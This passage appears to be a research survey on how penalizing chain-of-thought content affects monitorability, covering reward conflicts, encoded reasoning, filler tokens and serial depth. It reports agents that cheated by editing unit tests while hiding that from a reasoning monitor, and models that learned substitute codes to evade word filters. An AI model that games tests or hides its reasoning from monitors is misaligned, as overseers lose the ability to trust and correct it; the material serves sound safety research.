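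Accuracy on hard problems can show whether the search was lost. To distinguish good guesses from hidden search, researchers need evidence of the kind described in the last section, that the model rejected a candidate it never wrote. Finding the final answer early in the activations is not enough, because a model that guesses well would also have it early.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats a successful probe as weaker evidence than activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the model's activations and see whether its output changes. A probe that detects "fish" during a question about starfish may only reflect a word association.

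### When two parts of the reward conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety research blog, propose a way to predict when training will make a chain of thought less monitorable. They split the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{text}}$$

The output reward is an outcome reward. It acts on the computation behind the model's words, because the model has to do whatever work a good answer requires. The text reward depends only on the chain of thought and acts on the words the model writes there, so a chain-of-thought penalty is a negative text reward.

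They assume that the chain of thought is transparent at the start of training. In their experience, language models have a strong tendency to write out all the critical steps when they solve hard problems. Whether training breaks this habit depends on how the two rewards relate:

- The rewards are in conflict if text that earns a high text reward can't describe the computation that earns a high output reward. For example, suppose a coding model can only pass its tests by cheating and a monitor penalizes any reasoning about cheating. The model can then earn both rewards only by cheating without writing about it.
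- The rewards are orthogonal if some text earns a high text reward and also describes that computation accurately. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still announce in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- The rewards are aligned if writing text that earns a high text reward forces the model to do computation that improves its output. A penalty for faulty reasoning steps could work this way.

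Kaufmann and colleagues predict that only conflicting rewards will make the chain of thought less monitorable. OpenAI researchers had already reported an example in *CoT Monitoring*, where agents under heavy pressure from a monitor kept cheating and hid their intent.

To test the prediction, Kaufmann and colleagues paired several text rewards with the output rewards of two tasks. In one task, models put backdoors into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, models tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others.

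One of the conflicting rewards in the coin-flip task was a length penalty, which had nothing to do with coins or the monitor. The model still had to keep track of the coin, so it abbreviated its notes, and as a side effect a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. A looser length penalty would presumably not have been in conflict, because the model could have satisfied it with brief notes in plain English.

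Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimize than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong tendency to reason transparently, which takes a lot of pressure to overcome. They think it helps explain why models in some earlier experiments did not learn to hide their reasoning even though the reward favored hiding it.

The framework mainly covers reasoning that a model has to do in its chain of thought. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, the chain of thought can become uninformative even if it is never rewarded or penalized. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers rewarded only the models' outputs, but the reward contradicted the instructions. For example, they asked for an answer within a word limit and rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times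 the limit while their chains of thought mostly discussed staying within it. Across three such tasks, a monitor that read the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the cases in which the model exploited the reward. Exceeding a word limit doesn't take much written reasoning, which is probably why the chains of thought could differ so much from what the models did.

The framework implies that penalizing failed branches conflicts with the output reward only where the model needs written search. A clean trace accurately describes the work if the branches were redundant or the model can find the solution directly, but if the model has to rule out candidates in writing, an accurate trace has to include them. Going by Qin and colleagues' results, the same penalty could be harmless on Countdown but conflict with the output reward on hard Sudoku. A problem that needs written search early in training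 can also stop needing it as the model's guesses improve.

The outcome also depends on what the grader counts as a failed branch. If it penalizes only words like "wait", or allows short notes like those Beresnev and colleagues used, the model may be able to search openly with little penalty. But if it penalizes every mention of an abandoned candidate, the model can't record its search accurately without being penalized.

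A conflict could lead the model to hide the search, encode it, give up some accuracy, or keep searching openly and accept the penalty. The option that earns the most reward depends on how well each one works and how large the penalty is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can use any of five strategies on a set of hard problems. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each failed branch that the grader recognizes subtracts *c* from the reward. A strategy's average reward is its success rate minus *c* times its average number of recognized failed branches.

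| Strategy | Success rate | Recognized failed branches | Reward, *c* = 0.01 | Reward, *c* = 0.05 | Reward, *c* = 0.10 | Reward, *c* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible search | 0.90 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Better guesses | 0.88 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Search in unrecognized text | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Search in activations | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
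| No search | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With no penalty, visible search earns the most. Visible search and better guesses earn the same when 0.90 − 6*c* = 0.88 − 2*c*, so *c* = 0.005. Above that, better guesses earn the most until *c* reaches 0.015, after which searching in text that the grader doesn't recognize earns the most.

The result changes a lot if the model can't use some of these strategies:

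| Strategies missing | Best strategy as *c* rises |
|---|---|
| None | Visible search up to 0.005, better guesses up to 0.015, then unrecognized text |
| Better guesses | Visible search up to about 0.008, then unrecognized text |
| Unrecognized text | Visible search up to 0.005, better guesses up to 0.19, then activations |
| Better guesses and unrecognized text | Visible search up to about 0.067, then activations |
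| Better guesses, unrecognized text and activations | Visible search up to 0.10, then no search |

Search in activations has a low success rate here because the problems are hard. It becomes the best choice only if the model cannot encode its search and the penalty is large enough to outweigh the 40-point accuracy advantage of visible search. The developer would notice the change, because success would drop from 0.90 to 0.50. If the model moved its search to unrecognized text instead, success would drop by only 5 points, which the developer could easily mistake for the normal effect of shorter reasoning.

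A penalty too small to change how a model works on hard problems might still lead it to hide its search on easy ones. If hidden search succeeds 89% of the time on easy problems, and visible search still succeeds 90% of the time with six failed branches, hidden search earns more reward once *c* exceeds about 0.0017. This threshold is the accuracy lost by hiding the search divided by the number of penalized branches avoided.

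These thresholds assume that training responds to average reward. But the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which can greatly amplify a small penalty. Suppose all 16 outputs for an easy question are correct, half with six failed branches and half with two. Their rewards are 1 − 6*c* and 1 − 2*c*, with a mean of 1 − 4*c* and a standard deviation of 2*c*. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 for any positive *c*.

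If all 16 outputs are wrong, the advantages are again −1 and +1, so the model learns to try fewer approaches on the questions it can't yet solve. The penalty matters much less when some outputs are correct and others are wrong. With 4 correct outputs out of 16 and *c* = 0.01, a correct output with two failed branches has an advantage only about 0.09 higher than a correct output with six. Some versions of the algorithm, including the one used in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, subtract the mean but don't divide by the spread, so a small penalty stays small.

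### Why training may never find the best-paid strategy

The example shows which strategy earns the most reward, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce strategies that the model already sometimes uses. If the model uses a strategy once in 10,000 outputs, about one in 625 groups of 16 outputs will include it. If the model uses it once in a billion outputs, it will probably never appear in a normal training run, however high its reward would be.

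The strategy also has to work when it first appears. The success rate of 0.85 for unrecognized text assumes that the model is already fluent in the notation it uses. The first time a model writes its candidates in an unfamiliar notation, it may well lose track of them and get the answer wrong. If so, training makes the notation even rarer.

Training can also make a good strategy less likely when worse ones earn reward sooner. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyzes decision problems in which the best action becomes less and less likely early in training. The lower its probability falls, the harder it is for training to raise it again. A penalty might similarly train a model to make mediocre guesses long before it learns a better way to search.

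This favors strategies the model already has. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took three Qwen3 models that can either reason in a separate thinking section or answer directly, and trained them to answer directly. They left the thinking section empty and rewarded correct answers to math problems. The largest model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its answers also came to look more like its usual thinking, with words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rising from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer.

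When Zhu and colleagues tripled the change in the model's weights, about half of its answers contained the marker that normally ends a thinking section, although no such section had begun and the reward did not depend on the marker. Accuracy at the best setting reached 0.72, just short of the original model's 0.74 with its thinking section. Training seems to have restored a way of reasoning the model already had. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reported similar results with three models and three training methods. In the nine cases where accuracy rose and the activations moved toward the thinking mode, 42% to 79% of the improvement depended on that movement.

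Neither team penalized failed attempts, but their results are evidence that if a developer penalizes such attempts only in the thinking section, the search could quickly reappear in the answer, because the model can already reason there.

Encoded reasoning is harder for a model to learn if it has to invent a whole code at once. In the coin-flip experiments of *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), only one of three training runs reached the maximum reward, and models learned faster when the prompt suggested a code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that a newer model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately when given a scheme in its prompt, but never reliably learned to hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

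A model might be able to develop a code gradually. It could first leave out "wait", then the verdict on each candidate, then part of the arithmetic. Each version would differ only slightly from the last, so the model would be likely to produce it by chance, and each would earn a little more reward if the answer stayed correct. Eventually, a monitor might no longer recognize the search.

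## What happened when models were penalized for what their reasoning said?

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a coding agent that OpenAI penalized for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated often and no longer wrote about it.

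### A monitor that saw only the reasoning

OpenAI researchers began with a monitor that had no influence on training. While they trained the company's most advanced reasoning model on programming tasks, a weaker model, GPT-4o, looked for signs of cheating. The reasoning model had found two cheats that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made tests count as skipped. A simple text search could find both cheats afterward, so the researchers knew which runs the monitor should have flagged. GPT-4o caught 95% of them when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

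For the penalty experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced agent in the same kind of environment. In each task, the agent received a small codebase that failed some of its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what it should. The agent earned its reward if all the tests passed. The researchers told it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so.

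The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This gives a lower bound on cheating because it misses other cheats, such as writing the expected outputs directly into the code. On inspection, though, the researchers found that editing the tests was the cheat agents learned most easily.

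The monitor was again GPT-4o, but now it read only the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues withheld the agent's actions so they could study the text in isolation. This made hiding easy, because an agent could avoid detection by not mentioning that it had edited a test. The monitor would have caught the edit if it had seen the actions.

Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. By the halfway point, the monitor caught almost every case. Nobody had trained the monitor, and its recall, the share of cheats it caught, rose because the agent's intent to cheat became more explicit in its reasoning.

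### The penalized run

The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. If the agent revealed in its reasoning that it was cheating, it now received no more reward than if it had failed the tests.

Throughout training, this agent genuinely solved more tasks and cheated less than the unpenalized one. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the agent considers a few ways to fix the problem, names files to check and notes things to double-check. Then it edits a unit test to make it pass trivially.

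In a single run, some of the cheating stopped, genuine solutions became more common, and the model did not mention the cheating that remained. The monitor could not have revealed this mixture, because its flags would have disappeared whether the model stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. The researchers could see it only because they could also detect cheating by undoing the model's edits to the tests and running them again. It is hard to think of an equivalent check for trial and error, because a candidate that a model considers and drops in its activations leaves no trace in the answer, whereas an edited test stays in the codebase.

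The penalty helped at first. Baker and colleagues compared the penalized agent with an unpenalized one whose output they filtered by sampling up to 32 solutions and keeping the first that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the filtered agent and no more cheats, which the researchers call a strict improvement. About a quarter of the way into training, the penalized agent's rate of accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low. Filtering also had a drawback, because by the middle of training the unpenalized agent cheated so openly that the monitor often rejected all 32 of its solutions.

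An example with invented numbers may help explain why the improvement might come first. Suppose 100 early attempts include 20 genuine solutions, 30 cheats that the agent announces and 2 that it doesn't. Without the penalty, 52 attempts earn reward, and 32 of those are cheats. The penalty removes the reward for the 30 announced cheats, so 20 of the 22 attempts that still earn reward are genuine, and training mostly reinforces honest work.

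On tasks the agent can't solve, however, only unannounced cheats earn a reward. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a single rewarded output in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87, so training strongly reinforces even a rare unannounced cheat. As these cheats become more common, more groups contain one, and their frequency rises faster.

Baker and colleagues argue that after training with any imperfect monitor, the remaining bad behavior will be the kind the monitor misses. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating in every environment could stop training before the model starts hiding its cheating, but the researchers doubt that such a measure will exist for complex tasks. They suggest that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept somewhat worse or more expensive models, a tradeoff they call a monitorability tax.

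### Left out or unreadable

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor can fail. The chain of thought may lack the information the monitor needs, or it may contain it in a form the monitor can't read. They call a chain of thought faithful with respect to some property of the model's output, such as whether the agent cheated, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. They call it legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can get useful information about the property from it.

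In their example, a model compares two job applicants, Sally and Tim, and judges Sally more qualified but recommends Tim because it is prejudiced against women. If it writes this reasoning in French and the monitor knows only English, the text is faithful but illegible, and a bilingual monitor would catch the prejudice. If it writes in English about Tim's merits and leaves out its real reason, the text is unfaithful, and even a better reader would not find the prejudice in it.

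It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the information must have been in the text. But if every monitor fails, the text may be unfaithful or may use a code that nobody has cracked yet.

Unfaithful text corresponds roughly to internalized reasoning, and illegible text to encoded reasoning. The penalized coding agent seems to be a case of unfaithful text, since Baker and colleagues say it did not explicitly reason about its remaining cheats. They concluded this from reading traces and did not edit the text to test whether the harmless-looking sentences carried hidden information.

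A trace can be faithful about some properties but not others. For example, the cleaned 24 trace in the first section is faithful about whether the answer is right but not about how many combinations the model rejected.

The researchers also separate faithfulness from causation. If a model works out both its answer and an accurate account of that answer in its activations, the account is useful to a monitor even though it did not produce the answer. If half of the reasoning happens in the text and half in the activations, editing the text will change the answer but won't reveal how much of the reasoning is missing from the text.

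### Is a hidden cheat like a hidden search?

A penalty on failed attempts might not hide them in the same way, because the agent in this experiment had very little reasoning to hide. Once it noticed that it could edit the tests, it could cheat in one step, so it probably didn't need to write the sentence announcing the cheat. A model solving a hard Sudoku does need many of its failed attempts to find the solution.

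Even without a penalty, simple cheats don't always appear in the reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that chain-of-thought monitors were less effective against cheats that use superficial patterns or special formatting to fool a learned grader. They expect complex cheats to be much harder to hide, since the agent may have to reason about them explicitly. In one complex case during the frontier model's training, the agent replaced a whole software library with a local imitation and deleted or replaced 19 other files before the tests passed.

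They also expect this protection to weaken as models improve. Larger models do more computation for each token they write, and with enough training a model might develop a written language that monitors can't read. They offer these as possibilities and didn't test either one in the experiment.

The penalized agent also kept exploring in writing, typically weighing several strategies, because the monitor didn't flag this. The experiment therefore shows that a model can stop mentioning one kind of plan while the rest of its reasoning stays readable, but it didn't test what happens when the written exploration is itself penalized.

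The risk of trusting the penalty's own grader does carry over. If a grader counts failed branches, a drop in that count during training is as uninformative as the monitor's flags were in OpenAI's run. Checking for side effects only early in training is also risky, because a developer who did so in OpenAI's run would have seen improvement and found no side effects.

Failed attempts and cheating can also be connected within a trace. In another example from the frontier run, the agent considered cheating only after repeatedly failing to write a correct solution, and it ended up returning the error codes that the tests expected. A penalty on failed branches would discourage the agent from writing down the failures that explain why it turned to cheating.

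### Penalizing words that the task needs

Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues came closer to the case of failed attempts in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They chose tasks on which written reasoning makes models much more accurate, and they penalized words that would normally carry the essential information. Their monitor was a program that searched the chain of thought for forbidden strings. The reward was

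$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}}$$

where the task reward depends on the answer and the penalty on the forbidden strings.

In the simplest task, a model with 3 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct) multiplied two three-digit numbers, and the researchers penalized it for using the usual multiplication sign. The model switched to another way of writing multiplication. The researchers then penalized that as well, along with several related expressions, and the model switched again. When they extended the list of penalized strings to about 70, the model used an expression that wasn't on it. Training took longer each time, at about 60, 80 and 110 minutes.

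Skaf and colleagues call this reasoning hidden because their monitor could not detect it, but a person could have read all of it. It counts as encoded only relative to a very crude monitor. The method of multiplying did not change.

In the coin-flip task, the same model was told which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it had to report the final side. The researchers penalized the words for the two sides, and in the successful runs the model replaced them with arbitrary symbols. These symbols were closer to a real code, because they differed between runs and had no obvious link to what they stood for.

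The details of the reward explain why a code was worth finding. A correct answer in the proper format earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.1. The penalty for *n* forbidden words was

$$p_{\text{CoT}} = 1 - e^{-0.075n}$$

with small adjustments for less direct forms of the words. Suppose that a model names the coin's side ten times and that written tracking gives the right answer 98% of the time. These two figures are assumptions, but the rewards follow from the formulas.

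| Strategy | Accuracy | Forbidden words | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the coin openly | 98% | 10 | 0.45 |
| Guess | 50% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Track the coin in substitute symbols | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |

With eight or more forbidden words, a model would earn more reward by guessing than by tracking the coin openly. The penalty was therefore strong enough to make a model give up reasoning altogether unless it learned the code during training.

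### Did the substitutes carry the reasoning?

The model might have tracked the coin in its activations and written the symbols out of habit. To test this, the researchers wrote the start of the model's chain of thought on 320 problems and let the model continue. The model got 98% right both without this start and when the start was only a neutral label for the first flip. When the researchers added the same symbol after that label on every problem, accuracy fell to 56% for one symbol and 55% for the other. Guessing would give 50%.

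We would expect this result if the model relied on the written symbol. A fixed symbol is right on about half of the problems, and when it is wrong, the error carries through every later step to the final answer. If the model kept its 98% accuracy on the problems where the symbol was right, it must have answered only about an eighth of the others correctly. A model that tracked the coin internally would have ignored the false symbol far more often.

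This is good evidence that a penalty can produce encoded reasoning that the model relies on to reach its answer, a possibility Baker and colleagues had not tested. It isn't evidence about trial and error, because each step in tracking a coin has only one correct continuation, and the model never proposes a candidate and rejects it.

The penalty was also on vocabulary, so a model can change its words and keep its method. A grader that reads for meaning would be harder to evade, because the model would have to disguise that it had abandoned an attempt. Skaf and colleagues list their monitor's simplicity as a limitation of the study.

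### From some names to all names

The last task used stories in which characters act and form beliefs about what others know. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about those beliefs, such as where one character thinks another will look for a briefcase. It lost reward for writing the characters' names in its chain of thought. Every 96 training steps, the researchers tested it on stories with additional names not used in training.

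The model also used fewer names on the new stories, and substitutes appeared there almost as soon as the penalties began. It had evidently learned to avoid names in general, not just the penalized ones. Its task performance dipped when the names had nearly disappeared and recovered as it began to use substitutes. Some names then came back, so the model continued to incur some penalty.

This evidence is weaker than the coin-flip result. The researchers judged by hand which words were substitutes for names, and they did not repeat the test in which they wrote part of the reasoning themselves. Some of the sample traces are so confused that the odd names might be a sign of damage rather than a code.

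But if the finding holds up, penalizing only a few ways of signaling a failed attempt might teach a model to stop signaling failed attempts altogether. Skaf and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, which they did not test. A model that learns to disguise something harmless, because a developer wanted tidier reasoning, might later use the same skill to disguise something dangerous.

### How much work it took

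Models learn such codes less easily than the successful runs suggest. Only one of three coin-flip runs reached the maximum reward, even after extensive tuning that included settings meant to keep the model's outputs varied. The researchers also let the model learn the task before the penalties began, since this seemed to make a code easier to find. Training went faster when they added ready-made examples of rewarded outputs, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was producing the first ones.

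The unsuccessful attempts are just as informative, because they resemble other outcomes from the last section:

- Without extra safeguards, models answering questions about the stories often stopped reasoning in any useful way, and their performance fell. For the coin flips, the researchers penalized very short responses to prevent something similar.
- In preliminary work on the stories, they added the task score and the language score together. The model responded by writing random words that weren't names and made no attempt at the task. They then combined the scores in a way that gave almost no reward if either was close to zero.
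- When they penalized only the marked thinking section, the model often put more of its reasoning outside it. They moved the boundary so that everything before the final answer counted.

The researchers wanted to study encoded reasoning, so they closed off the alternatives until they got it. A developer who only wants tidier traces might end up with any of these results. The experiments show that a penalty can lead a model to encode its reasoning, but we can't infer from them how often that would happen.

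The prompt also affected the results. In early runs, it included an ordinary instruction to write final answers in a particular format. The model began applying that format to names in its reasoning, which happened to get them past the monitor and gave the model a first step toward evasion. The researchers then removed the instruction.

### Can models control their reasoning when told to?

Researchers have also studied whether models can shape their reasoning on request, an ability they call chain-of-thought controllability. If models can't keep a word out of their reasoning when asked, they seem unlikely to be able to hide trial and error there.

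OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, covers 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase. Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 15.4% of reasoning traces followed the instruction. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

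Larger models complied somewhat more, and all models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut compliance by more than a factor of ten.

Even when a model avoids a word, it often still uses the idea. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), working with the evaluation organization METR, describe a physics problem about the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on which a model had to reason without the word "uncertainty". The model succeeded by not naming the principle, but it still had to use the principle to solve the problem. This counts as control on the test, but a monitor that understood physics would have lost no information.

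Some kinds of control over reasoning affect monitoring more than others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style mostly had more monitorable reasoning, while skill at leaving things out was sometimes associated with less monitorable reasoning. A penalty on failed branches rewards skill at leaving things out, because a model can avoid the penalty by omitting those branches.

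The low scores are also no longer typical of the newest models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its latest model is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that the company's own tests showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

### Why instructions are a poor guide to training

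Even if controllability had stayed low, that would be weak evidence about what a penalty can do. An instruction tests whether a model can change its habits immediately in response to one sentence in its prompt. Training, as the last section explained, only needs the model to produce the desired behavior occasionally.

By this standard, the scores aren't low. Suppose a model leaves out a penalized phrase and still gets the answer right in 1% of its outputs. With 16 outputs per question, about 15% of groups will contain at least one such output for training to reinforce. Even at 0.1%, the lowest score in OpenAI's tests, about 1.6% of groups will contain one.

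In the penalty experiments, OpenAI's coding agent learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning, and the model in the main coin-flip experiment learned to use a code. Both learned this from reward alone, without being told to do it.

A small amount of direct training can also make models' reasoning follow instructions more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each of reasoning that followed an instruction. Average compliance on a separate set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. They think the training only brought out an ability the models already had. They also point out that a model might be able to control its reasoning for its own purposes but still not do so when prompted. They did not test whether fine-tuning made the models harder to monitor.

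Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning that another model had rewritten in the voices of various characters. The examples contained nothing about hiding or monitors. But when the trained models had to carry out a covert side task alongside their main one, their reasoning gave a monitor less evidence of the side task, even when nobody had asked them to conceal it. They concealed much more when told to.

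The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI found that it reduced controllability in the small mathematics model, but Yong and colleagues cite later OpenAI research in which controllability rose during the training of Astra-class models. The small model's reward did not favor control over the reasoning, whereas a penalty on the reasoning's content would, so the drop in that model does not suggest that penalized models will keep reasoning openly.

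Low controllability does make a model less likely to hide its search on its own the first time it has a reason to. It may also slow learning under a penalty, because the model will rarely hide its search at first.

The need to write reasoning down is a firmer obstacle to hiding it. The models that Yong and colleagues trained became less monitorable on both kinds of side task, but the loss was less than half as large when the models needed written reasoning to solve the task. Long tasks with many steps were also harder to conceal. The researchers warn that this protection may shrink as models learn to solve more problems without writing anything down.

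## How much trial and error can run in activations?

A penalty can move trial and error into a model's activations only if the model can do it there. An ordinary transformer can test many candidates at once, but it can take only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before it has to write a token.

### Wide but shallow

The search in the 24 game suits a transformer because no sequence of calculations depends on how another one turned out. With four numbers there are 36 possible first calculations, 18 second calculations after each of those, and 6 third calculations after each of those, so a complete search contains 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,572 calculations. A wide enough network could do all the first calculations at once, then all the second ones, then all the third ones, and compare the results with 24 in a fourth round.

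Hard Sudoku is less suitable. A solver that follows one line until it fails has to take its steps in order, because each failure determines what it tries next. It could follow every option at once, but the number of branches multiplies with each step. Fifty cells with two options each have 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where a person can read what the model is doing. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding up 4 numbers takes two rounds and adding up 1,000 takes ten. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper bounds between 4,490 and 11,662. The bound for the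 largest model is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth, although the model then does far more computation in total.

Each token a model writes lets it run another forward pass, so a trace of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in a row, each of which can build on the last. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a model that has tested hundreds of candidates in one pass can't record all the results in the next token.

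Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* applies a similar measure to current open models. It counts operations differently, so its numbers aren't comparable with those for Gemma above. For a standard transformer with *L* layers and hidden states of *D* numbers, the depth is roughly

$$L \times (4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

A model with 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the size of the hidden states would add only 240. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. Developers of closed models don't publish their models' depth, but Redwood Research would be surprised if any exceeded twice that maximum. It adds that the reasoning of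 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, and that the cause is unclear, but public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being part of it.

Written and hidden reasoning therefore have different strengths. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a graph of small calculations, with an arrow from each calculation to those that use its result. They prove that a chain of thought can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of calculations. A latent reasoning model needs a number of passes proportional to the length of the longest chain of arrows. A complete search in the 24 game would take thousands of written calculations but about four latent passes.

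The latent model has to be large enough to do a whole round of calculations at once, and the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Chains of thought also have the advantage of randomness, because models choose their tokens partly at random. Xu and Sato prove that, for certain problems, this randomness lets a chain of thought estimate the number of solutions, which a deterministic latent model can't do. Randomness also helps with trial and error, since a model that samples its tokens can start with a different candidate on each run.

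### Answering without a chain of thought

These depths count operations such as additions and multiplications, so they don't show how many steps of reasoning fit into one pass. Researchers can measure that more directly by making a model answer without a chain of thought, or by allowing it only filler tokens between the question and the answer. Filler tokens are text unrelated to the problem, such as dots or the successive numbers in a count.

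A fixed row of dots can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed. But the model processes every dot through all its layers, and the answer can draw on those computations. Filler dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, without increasing the number of steps it can do in sequence.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than without. Three more recent studies found that many newer models do benefit: Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

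| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fairly easy competition math | 45% | 51% | Redwood Research |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2-fact addition | 21.1% | 24.1% | *Reading Between the Dots* |
| Kimi K2 | 2-fact addition | 27.3% | 35.6% | *Reading Between the Dots* |
| GPT-5.5 | 4-digit multiplication | 98.5% | 100% | *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* |

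The gains vary a lot between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 models and found the largest gains in Gemini 3 and Claude Opus and no significant gain in GLM-5. It warns against using its figures to rank models, partly because some companies' interfaces don't let researchers write the start of the model's response. Factors other than capability also matter. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), which tested open models on general-knowledge and science questions, smaller models gained up to 12 percentage points and larger ones gained much less.

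*Reading Between the Dots* found that filler placed before the question brought no improvement on its tasks. That fits the explanation that the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, which it can't do until it has read the question. It also makes it less likely that filler helps only by changing the prompt in some way the model happens to respond to. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, about questions that require chaining two or three facts, reports that repeating the problem several times helps about as much as filler.

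The most relevant result for penalizing a chain of thought is that a model can produce the filler itself. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when given a few examples and told not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Under a penalty on content, a model could in principle write harmless text while doing the computation in its activations. A length penalty would make this harder because it also takes away the positions where the computation happens.

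Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model. At baseline, GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out any steps, so a penalty like the one Skaf and colleagues put on multiplication signs would give it no reason to invent a new notation.

However, multiplication and adding two facts both follow fixed procedures. These results show that models do useful work while writing nothing meaningful, but they don't show that any of this work consists of testing and rejecting candidates.

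### How many steps fit into one pass?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the number of dependent steps with a puzzle whose depth they could set exactly. The puzzle is a star-shaped network with a source in the middle and several branches of equal length. The model gets a list of all the links and a target, which is the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the path from the source to the target. The branches look alike near the source, so the model has to trace the whole path to work out the answer.

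The researchers trained each model on a single depth and corrected only its final answer, so the model got no credit for working out part of the path.

| Model and condition | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not trained | 7 |
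| Best fine-tuned models, trained at depth 5 and tested on deeper puzzles | 8 |
| Control that writes out its steps | 20, the most attempted |

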